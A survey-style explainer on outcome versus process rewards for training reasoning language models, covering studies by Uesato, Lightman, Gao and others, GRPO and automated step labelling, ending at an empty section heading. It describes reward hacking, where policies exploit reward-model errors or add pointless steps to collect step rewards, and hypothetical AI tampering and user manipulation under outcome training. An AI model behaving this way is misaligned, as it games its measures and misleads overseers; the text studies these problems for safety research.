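# Outcome rewards and process rewards in training reasoning language models

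## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Outcome rewards and process rewards are two ways of scoring a language model's work when training it to reason. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the finished result, such as a correct final number or a program that passes its tests. A process reward, or step reward, is a score for each step of the working.

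The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and for a language model the action can be a single token or a whole line of reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line as one action, so their policy maps a problem and the steps so far to a next step.

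### One problem, three solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One of its problems shows the difference between rewarding answers and rewarding steps. Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk in the afternoon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn, at $3.50 a gallon?

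1. This morning she got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. Altogether she had 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. She earned 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

Suppose a model writes two other solutions. The first matches the solution above until the last line, where the model multiplies incorrectly and gets 606. In the second, the model makes a mistake at step 3, writing that Mrs. Lim sold 24 gallons and kept 176, but it still multiplies 176 by 3.50 and gets 616.

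| Solution | Final answer | Outcome reward | Process reward, steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 616 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Slip in the last multiplication | 606 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| "Sold" and "left" swapped | 616 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The step scores follow the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

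The outcome reward for the solution with the slip is a single zero, which doesn't distinguish the three good steps from the bad one. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and step rewards address it directly if the step scores are correct. The outcome reward also gives the swapped solution full marks despite its false statement. A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct is called a trace error.

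Uesato and colleagues give an example of a trace error from a model they had trained on final answers alone. The question was how many face masks a man named Tyrion uses every two days, and the model wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" before reaching the correct answer, 12. They chose the example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that rewarding only the final answer can leave nonsensical steps in a solution that reaches the right number.

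### Where the score comes from

The judge that takes the fewest resources is a verifier, a check on the result that needs no learned judgement. For the Mrs. Lim problem, a few lines of code can compare the final number with 616. For a programming task, the verifier runs the program on test cases. Older papers use the word differently. The "verifiers" in the title of Cobbe and colleagues' paper were language models trained to estimate whether a solution was correct.

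Such a trained judge is a reward model, and there are two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution ends in a correct answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. The two differ in their training labels. Uesato and colleagues trained both models to make a prediction after every step. For the ORM, the target at each step was whether the whole solution reached the right answer, so the swapped solution would supply the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 and the one with the slip 0, 0, 0, 0. For the PRM, the target was whether the steps so far were correct, which gives the step scores in the table. Code can produce the ORM's labels from an answer key, whereas people read the solutions to produce the PRM's labels.

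*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes PRMs whose labels record whether a step is correct from PRMs whose labels record its value, the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. The two labels usually agree, but they can differ at step 3 of the swapped solution. That step is false, yet the next line still produces 616, so a PRM that had learned to predict success could reasonably give the step a high score.

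### Choosing a solution and training on it

A reward model has two quite different uses, and a good deal of confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

A reward model can also choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. A learned reward model is useful here because a deployed system has no answer key. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the top-ranked one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested their reward models only by best-of-N selection and chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, they multiplied its step probabilities together, so one doubtful step can give a solution a low score.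 Four steps at 0.95 each give about 0.81, while steps at 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.90 give about 0.26.

The other use is to train the policy, with the reward model's scores as the reward. A reward model that works well for selection may still fail here, because it gives some bad solutions high scores. When the policy is fixed, those solutions appear only as often as the policy happens to produce them. Training makes high-scoring solutions more frequent, then samples from the updated policy and repeats, so in effect it searches for the reward model's errors. The result is reward hacking, where the policy gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

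Choosing the sample that a trained judge scores highest is also a search, though a milder one. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved as the number of samples rose to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to incorrect solutions that the judge scored highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for both uses. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and called its score the "gold" score. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised against a proxy either by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell. They call this *overoptimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines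 as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

They fitted a curve to each method. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has shifted. The gold score R then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

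with α and β fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is the gain from optimising and β the damage from the proxy's errors. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β.

The important difference here is how far each method moves along its curve. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Best-of-N selection therefore stays close to the policy that generated the reward model's training examples, while reinforcement learning can move far from it.

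Reinforcement learning is not a worse optimiser than best-of-N selection. The two methods look much alike at a given proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The danger lies in continuing to optimise past that peak. The experiment used general instructions and a stand-in for human preference, so the shape of the curves is a better guide to mathematical reasoning than the numbers.

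In mathematics, too, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found direct evidence that reward models which did well at selecting solutions could fail to help training or even harm it. They also found that a policy could collect PRM reward by adding pointless steps. Part of the reason is that when training adds up step rewards, every extra step with a positive score raises the total. An extra step can't raise a solution's score when selection multiplies step probabilities, because no probability exceeds 1.

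Later PRMs have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on PRM scores alone and got rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reward hacking is structural because reward models work only on the surface of the text. Liu and colleagues take a more moderate view, that PRMs are often the better choice for selection or search in multi-step problems but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. They add that a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad may not predict how well it serves either purpose.

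### How an outcome reward changes the policy

Training with an outcome reward uses one number at the end of a solution to alter the thousands of token choices that led to it. The most relevant algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used to train a reasoning model with rewards based on checking its answers.

For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and a verifier gives each answer i a reward r_i, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

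$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how far an answer's reward is above or below its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

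DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to the milk problem end in 616. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive advantages and twelve negative ones sum to zero because the algorithm compares answers only within the group.

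The size of each advantage depends on how hard the question is for the policy. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If only one answer in 16 is correct, it gets about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) points out. Some recent work, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the milk example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, and questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong would carry less weight relative to the rest.

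The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. In the token-by-token form of the algorithm, let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximises, averaged over tokens and answers,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

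where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a token in a correct answer, raising ρ pays until it reaches 1 + ε, and beyond that there is no further gain. The clipping thus limits how much a single batch of answers can change the policy. DeepSeek-AI's version also subtracts a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy.

A is the same number for every token of an answer. If the swapped solution is among the four that end in 616, its false sentence about selling 24 gallons gets +1.73, like the rest of the solution. If the solution with the slip is among the twelve failures, its three correct steps get −0.58, as does the bad multiplication. *VeriGate* describes this as the lack of any explicit mechanism for credit assignment between steps. A process reward could give the correct steps and the bad multiplication different numbers, but in most cases those numbers would have to come from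 a PRM, and training is apt to exploit a PRM's errors.

Outcome rewards rely on an exact check of the final answer but apply the same reward to good and bad steps. Process rewards judge each step, but those judgements can be wrong. Which method trains better reasoners matters particularly to those who thought process rewards were safer because they favour reasoning that people can follow and approve. Developers may not choose the safer method if it produces weaker models.

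## The case for rewarding steps, 2022 to 2023

The safety argument for process rewards came before most of the experiments. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought explained why the research organisation, which was building an AI research assistant, had committed to process-based systems. They claimed almost none of the ideas as new and gave most of the credit to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a natural language task. OpenAI followed with a much larger study of reward models in May 2023.

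### Why steps seemed safer

Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. At the outcome-based end, developers adjust a whole system until its final results score well, regardless of what its parts are doing. At the process-based end, they divide a task into pieces that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece. People often trust work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules, not because they had launched several telescopes to see which ones worked.

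They claimed that one benefit of rewarding steps would be more useful models. Some of the tasks people most want help with, such as forecasting decades ahead or setting policy, produce outcomes too late or too rarely to train on. If developers can break such a task into short pieces, people can demonstrate and judge each piece now.

They also expected process-based systems to be safer. An outcome measure is a proxy that can't fully separate good results from results that only look good. This matters little while systems are bad at gaming the measure. But for a much more capable system, compromising sensors or corrupting institutions might be easier than doing the task well, and training on outcomes would reward the tampering.

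In their example of a business adviser, an outcome-based system learns to recommend the trades and hires that turn out to make money. A process-based system learns to recommend decisions that a human supervisor, after a thorough review with AI tools, judges to be good before the results are known. Its training doesn't depend on the eventual profits, so it would get no extra reward for the proceeds of a hidden fraud.

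The AI developer Anthropic made a similar case in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It compared process-oriented learning to practising with an expert coach, who works on a learner's method and may not care much about success in practice rounds. A step would earn a reward only if people could see a justification for it, so human experts would still understand each step an AI system takes. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

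A common worry about advanced AI is that it will pursue sub-goals such as acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any final goal. Anthropic expected process-oriented training to discourage this because people, or models standing in for them, would give negative feedback on individual steps towards acquiring resources. This works only if the overseers recognise such steps.

Uesato and colleagues gave a reason for rewarding steps that requires less of the overseers. In AI safety, a process-based objective rewards each action according to an overseer's judgement of that action, not its later results. An action that gathers resources therefore earns no reward from the later successes those resources make possible, even if the overseer never noticed what the action was for.

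Their example is an assistant that talks to the same user many times. With illustrative numbers, suppose the user would rate a plain answer 8 out of 10 and a manipulative one 7, but the manipulative answer makes the user easier to please and raises each of the next ten ratings by one point. Training on total satisfaction favours manipulation, which loses one point now and gains ten later. Training on each answer's own rating favours the plain answer. The assistant might still influence the user's preferences, but this training wouldn't push it to do so.

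Rewarding every step doesn't by itself make an objective process-based. A person scoring a step might judge it by its result, which is still outcome feedback, only given for each step. An algorithm that credits a step with the rewards of later steps also restores the incentive to influence those rewards. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with a PRM, they treated each step as a separate episode, so no step was credited with the scores of later steps.

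A drawback of process-based methods is that people have to understand the task. Developers can optimise a computer chip's layout for power use and area without knowing why a good layout works, whereas a process-based approach would need detailed expertise in designing layouts. Uesato and colleagues accepted that process-based methods could compete in general only if human understanding improved, perhaps with help from AI systems.

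Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that process-based systems would lose out to end-to-end training, as earlier structured systems had in computer vision and language processing. They conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric, but hoped that advanced process-based systems could resist the shift by evaluating proposed changes to themselves and rejecting those that made a component's role less clear. A commenter on their post asked why anyone maintaining such a system would add that rule, given the strong pressure to optimise for the outcome.

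### A first comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K, using 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter base model and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

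The most outcome-based method began with a prompt containing five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones that reached the right answer. They repeated the cycle with the improved model for a total of five rounds. This form of reinforcement learning is called expert iteration. It leaves wrong solutions out of the training data, whereas GRPO directly lowers their probability.

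The most process-based method used no reward. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, so people had written every step it learned from. The paper's main comparison is therefore between imitating good working and reinforcing right answers, and step rewards come only from the process reward model (PRM).

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem. Without a reward model, the system returned the most common final answer. With one, it weighted each solution's vote by its score. The table gives the error rates for the most relevant combinations.

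| How the model learned | Reward model at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
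| Human-written solutions, then right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| ORM scores only | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Reinforcement learning using only correct final answers produced nearly as few final-answer errors as training on human-written solutions. The error rates were 23.5% and 22.3% respectively without a reward model, and 16.6% and 14.8% with an ORM. Reinforcement learning needed much less supervision, since a final answer is one to four tokens per question and a full solution is hundreds. The comparison slightly favours reinforcement learning, because the researchers picked the best of its five rounds using error on the test problems.

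The trace errors differed more. Training directly on right answers from the five-example prompt gave 12.4% at best, while the paper reports 3.8% for its best process-based method, which used a PRM both in training and at test time. Imitation with a PRM only at test time did about as well, at 3.5%.

These figures are uncertain. For each method, two people rated the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems. The lower end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper end counts those in which either did. The 12.4% figure is about 25 solutions, and 3.8% is about 8. If both raters have to agree, the counts fall to about four and one. The ranges also overlap, although training on right answers alone did worse than training on human-written solutions in every comparison. It is fairly safe to conclude that training on answers alone left more bad steps,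 but not that it left three times as many.

The raters agreed on 87% of the solutions they checked for trace errors, but most of the solutions were sound, so two raters who approved nearly everything would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.915 on the training data, where raters had to find the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear mistake, while an error in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. One of five randomly chosen "trace errors" in the paper's appendix is a solution that the researchers considered correct but a rater had marked down for a blank line.

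People found it hardest to agree on solutions that reach the right answer. This complicates the argument for step labels, because human judgement has most to add on those solutions, where an answer check misses any errors.

The model's starting point mattered as well as the reward. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions before rewarding it for correct final answers, trace error with an ORM at test time was 3.7%, about the same as for the PRM methods. Without a reward model, the outcome-reward training lowered final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but that change was not statistically significant. Outcome rewards therefore did little visible damage to a model that had already learned to write sensible working.

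### Reward models trained on answers learned to judge steps

The most surprising result was that the ORM's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with answer labels (77%), the kind of label it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. In the milk problem from the previous section, a model can recognise that 68 − 18 is 50 without working out that the correct final answer is 616.

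Outcome labels could therefore improve the reasoning steps indirectly. When the researchers started from the five-example prompt and trained on the ORM's scores instead of directly on right answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. This method used no human labels for individual steps. The researchers warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In a subject where they often do, an ORM would get less training signal for telling right steps from wrong ones.

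Human step labels, by contrast, took a lot of work to collect. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who didn't agree well enough with other annotators. The annotators counted a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The final training set had 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. It was so small that the researchers made the PRM by training the finished ORM further on these labels.

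Both models served as rewards for training a policy. For the ORM, the policy generated 96 complete solutions and learned from the one with the highest score. For the PRM, it generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and continued from there until it reached an answer. When the matching reward model also selected solutions at test time, the two policies had almost equal final-answer error rates, 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM.

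The PRM looked weaker when the policy gave only one answer, choosing the most probable token each time. Error was 34.4% after training on PRM scores, 31.2% with ORM scores and 35.0% with final-answer correctness alone, compared with 41.1% for imitation without reinforcement learning. Selecting one step at a time may have been part of the problem. Doing so at test time raised the PRM's final-answer error by about one percentage point, apparently because all 96 candidates for a difficult step often contained the same mistake, while complete solutions varied more.

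Correct reasoning steps did have a practical benefit when a model could decline to answer. The researchers let each system skip the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident. Final-answer error on the remaining questions fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for a model trained on human-written solutions and used with a PRM at test time. It fell only threefold for the model trained on right answers alone. The researchers thought that correct steps might make a reward model's confidence more reliable, but they hadn't tested this.

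None of the methods had a clear advantage on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder dataset of competition mathematics, they all got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong.

### When to reward outcomes

Uesato and colleagues concluded from their results and the safety argument that outcome feedback generally suits tasks with a reliable and complete evaluation metric, and process feedback suits the rest. A metric can be reliable without being complete. Comparing a number with the GSM8K answer key is very reliable, and it's fairly complete for someone who only needs the number, but not for a pupil who wants to learn from the solution, because the check ignores the explanation. Similarly, in question answering, readers can hardly rely on an answer without seeing the sources that led to it.

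The researchers expected the choice between outcome and process rewards to matter more outside mathematics. In a maths problem, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound working. In other tasks, undesirable behaviour can increase the reward, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. This expectation was reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it because GSM8K problems involve no users to manipulate. The safety argument still rested on reasoning about incentives, while the evidence covered errors in reasoning traces for school arithmetic.

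### Many more labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared ORMs and PRMs again with a stronger base model, GPT-4, on problems from MATH. They also collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had used.

The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was valid but a poor suggestion. In nearly all of the work, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This reduced labelling costs and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because step labels then gave the same information for correct solutions and added only the position of the first mistake for incorrect ones.

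To choose which solutions to label, the researchers sampled many, scored them with their latest PRM, and sent the labellers those that scored well but had the wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so a human label was especially informative. The researchers then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, ten times in all. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that a version of this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

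Answer keys therefore helped greatly in collecting the step labels. Lightman and colleagues used them to find wrong solutions that the PRM had scored highly, and the labellers could see the correct final answer while they worked. On a task with no answer key, step labels would be harder to collect and probably less accurate. Lightman and colleagues also saw no simple way to automate the labelling, although later researchers estimated step labels from sampled continuations, as *LeanPRM* (2026) describes.

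To compare the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that they had kept out of training. Each reward model chose one solution per problem, and an automatic check graded the final answer of that solution. The researchers ran a similar test with 100 solutions per problem on questions from two mathematics competitions and from Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take. These competitions and exams came out after GPT-4's training data was collected. The researchers reported the following shares of problems solved.

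| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, best of 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 recent exam and competition questions, best of 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM did best at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. More samples contain more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that a reward model might score too highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples, while the PRM did not. On the calculus and chemistry exams, the ORM did worse than a majority vote.

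The exam results showed that the PRM worked on new questions of a similar kind, but did not establish that it would work on much harder ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems more challenging than those in GSM8K and MATH.

### Why step labels helped

The large comparison wasn't a clean one. The ORM had learned from ten times as many solutions as the PRM, but the PRM's solutions had been carefully chosen, and most of them were wrong. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with much smaller models. Here the large PRM took the place of the human labellers, much as a large reward model had supplied the "gold" scores for Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions,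 with different labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake
- a single label from the large PRM for the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step did
- a single label from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and answer checking came last.

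The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label comes from trace errors, which an answer check misses and the large PRM often detects. But step labels still beat the large PRM's whole-solution labels, even though the large PRM produced both and they reflected the same mistakes. The step labels added the location of the mistake. This is the best evidence from the period that easier credit assignment, not just stricter marking, made PRMs more reliable.

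A rough calculation shows why the location of the first mistake should matter most on hard problems. Suppose 95 of every 100 solutions fail. Learning that one failed gives only log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits of information, because failure was likely anyway. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its position adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Lightman and colleagues thought the large PRM's labels for whole solutions were a more relevant baseline for outcome supervision than answer checking, because they believed MATH exaggerated the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. They left readers to decide. But a developer without step labels couldn't have trained the large PRM, so answer checking is closer to the cheap alternative to step labeling.

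They also used this experiment to explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers. In the small-scale results, a modest number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and process supervision had a clear advantage only when the amounts were comparable. This explanation is consistent with the earlier PRM's training on just 1,560 labelled solutions, but the two studies also differed in their models and problems.

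### The "negative alignment tax"

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision had a *negative* alignment tax. They argued that it was safer, because it rewarded reasoning that people endorsed, and that it also solved more problems. If that were generally true, developers would adopt process supervision out of self-interest.

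In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the post announcing the research, OpenAI limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would generalise.

The argument has a bigger gap than the restriction to mathematics, because Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among solutions from a fixed policy. The safety benefit is supposed to come from training a policy on step rewards, so that it learns to reason in ways people approve of. The increase from 72.4% to 78.2% reflects better selection and does not show whether a policy trained on the PRM's scores would be safer or more capable.

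The researchers had also used a mild form of outcome selection, rather than process supervision, when fine-tuning the policy. To teach it to put each step on a new line, they trained it on generated solutions that reached the right answer. They didn't intend this to teach new skills.

The first sentence of OpenAI's post made the distinction easy to miss. It described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. The paper stated that its experiments deliberately left that training out, and described it as a natural next step.

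The distinction matters because even this PRM made mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted five favourable cases out of 30, one for each colour, and the PRM accepted this count. The correct number is ten, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from.

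*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still cites both early papers for the claim that PRMs are more reliable than ORMs, but warns that a PRM is also a learned judge that can be gamed. Lightman and colleagues provide good evidence that PRMs are more reliable for selecting solutions. For training, the only direct comparison in the two papers is by Uesato and colleagues, whose policies trained on PRM and ORM scores finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other on final answers. Because the study had so few step labels, this result was weak evidence that either method puts training at a disadvantage.

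## Step rewards inside reinforcement learning, 2024

Human step labels were slow and expensive to collect, so from the end of 2023 several groups generated them automatically. They used these labels to train process reward models (PRMs), then trained policies with the PRMs' rewards. The results ranged from steady gains to a collapse well below the policy's starting performance.

### Labelling steps without people

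In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with an answer key and a second language model, which they called the completer. To label a step, they gave the completer the problem and the solution up to that step. The completer finished the solution N times, and code compared each final answer with the key. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by playing on from it.

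A label made this way is a rollout label, and it has a hard and a soft version. If c of the N continuations reach the right answer, then

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}$$

Suppose the completer continues the milk problem eight times from the line "Altogether she had 200 gallons", and five continuations end in 616. The hard label for that line is 1 and the soft label is 0.625.

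Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step. At five steps per solution, that would take nearly 18 million continuations. They acknowledged that the computing cost was high but said it was well below the cost of human annotation. They found that hard and soft labels worked about equally well, and trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience.

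To check the labels, they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time with four continuations, and accuracy fell with more. They blamed false positives, which are wrong steps from which a continuation still reached the right answer.

Some simple probability shows why extra continuations can hurt. If the completer has a chance p of reaching the right answer from a given step, the hard label is positive with probability

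$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time from a wrong step, perhaps by correcting the mistake, that step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. A sound step in a problem so hard that the completer also succeeds only 10% of the time gets a negative label 66% of the time with four continuations and 43% with eight. With more continuations, more sound steps on hard problems get positive labels, but so do more wrong steps. Soft labels don't solve this, since both steps would average 0.1.

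### The first gains from training on step scores

Wang and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. They compared this with PPO using an ORM's scores, and with fine-tuning the policy once on its own correct solutions. The table gives the share of problems each model solved when it wrote one solution, always choosing the most probable token.

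| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM outperformed the ORM in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the ORM was a weak baseline because it only estimated whether each solution was correct, when the researchers could have checked exactly with their answer key. The experiment is good evidence that a PRM can be a better training reward than an ORM, but it doesn't show whether a PRM can improve on an exact check. The fine-tuned models did learn from checked answers, but only from solutions that the starting model had written, and without any penalty for wrong ones.

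The PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting after step-by-step PPO. With 256 Mistral-7B solutions to each MATH problem, the PRM chose a correct one 37.3% of the time before PPO, and the majority vote was correct 35.1% of the time. After PPO, the figures were 41.1% for the PRM and 42.3% for the majority vote. Wang and colleagues thought the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

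Two months later, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and compared an outcome version of the algorithm with a process version. In the process version, a PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all those step scores and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

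$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,\geq\, \text{step}(t)} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here r_{i,j} is the score of step j in solution i, and R is the set of all step scores in the group. Tokens in different steps can now get different advantages.

The process version of GRPO scored highest on both benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The outcome version came second, ahead of a method that repeatedly fine-tuned the policy on its latest correct solutions. Both versions of GRPO again took their rewards from learned models. The fine-tuning method used exact answer checks, but it gave every correct solution the same weight and never penalized wrong ones, so its third place could easily be due to the algorithm rather than the reward. The comparison did not include GRPO with answer checks as the reward, the combination DeepSeek-AI later used for DeepSeek-R1.

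*DeepSeekMath* also describes repeatedly retraining the reward model on solutions from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data, for cases where the policy has improved too much for the old reward model to judge it well. Two rounds of this further improved a 7-billion-parameter policy, with most of the gain in the first round.

Adding up the scores of later steps creates a different problem, because it can favor longer solutions. If every step scores half a standard deviation above the mean, the first step gets an advantage of +2 in a four-step solution and +4 in an eight-step solution, even if the extra steps bring the solution no closer to the answer.

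### Adding step scores to unit tests

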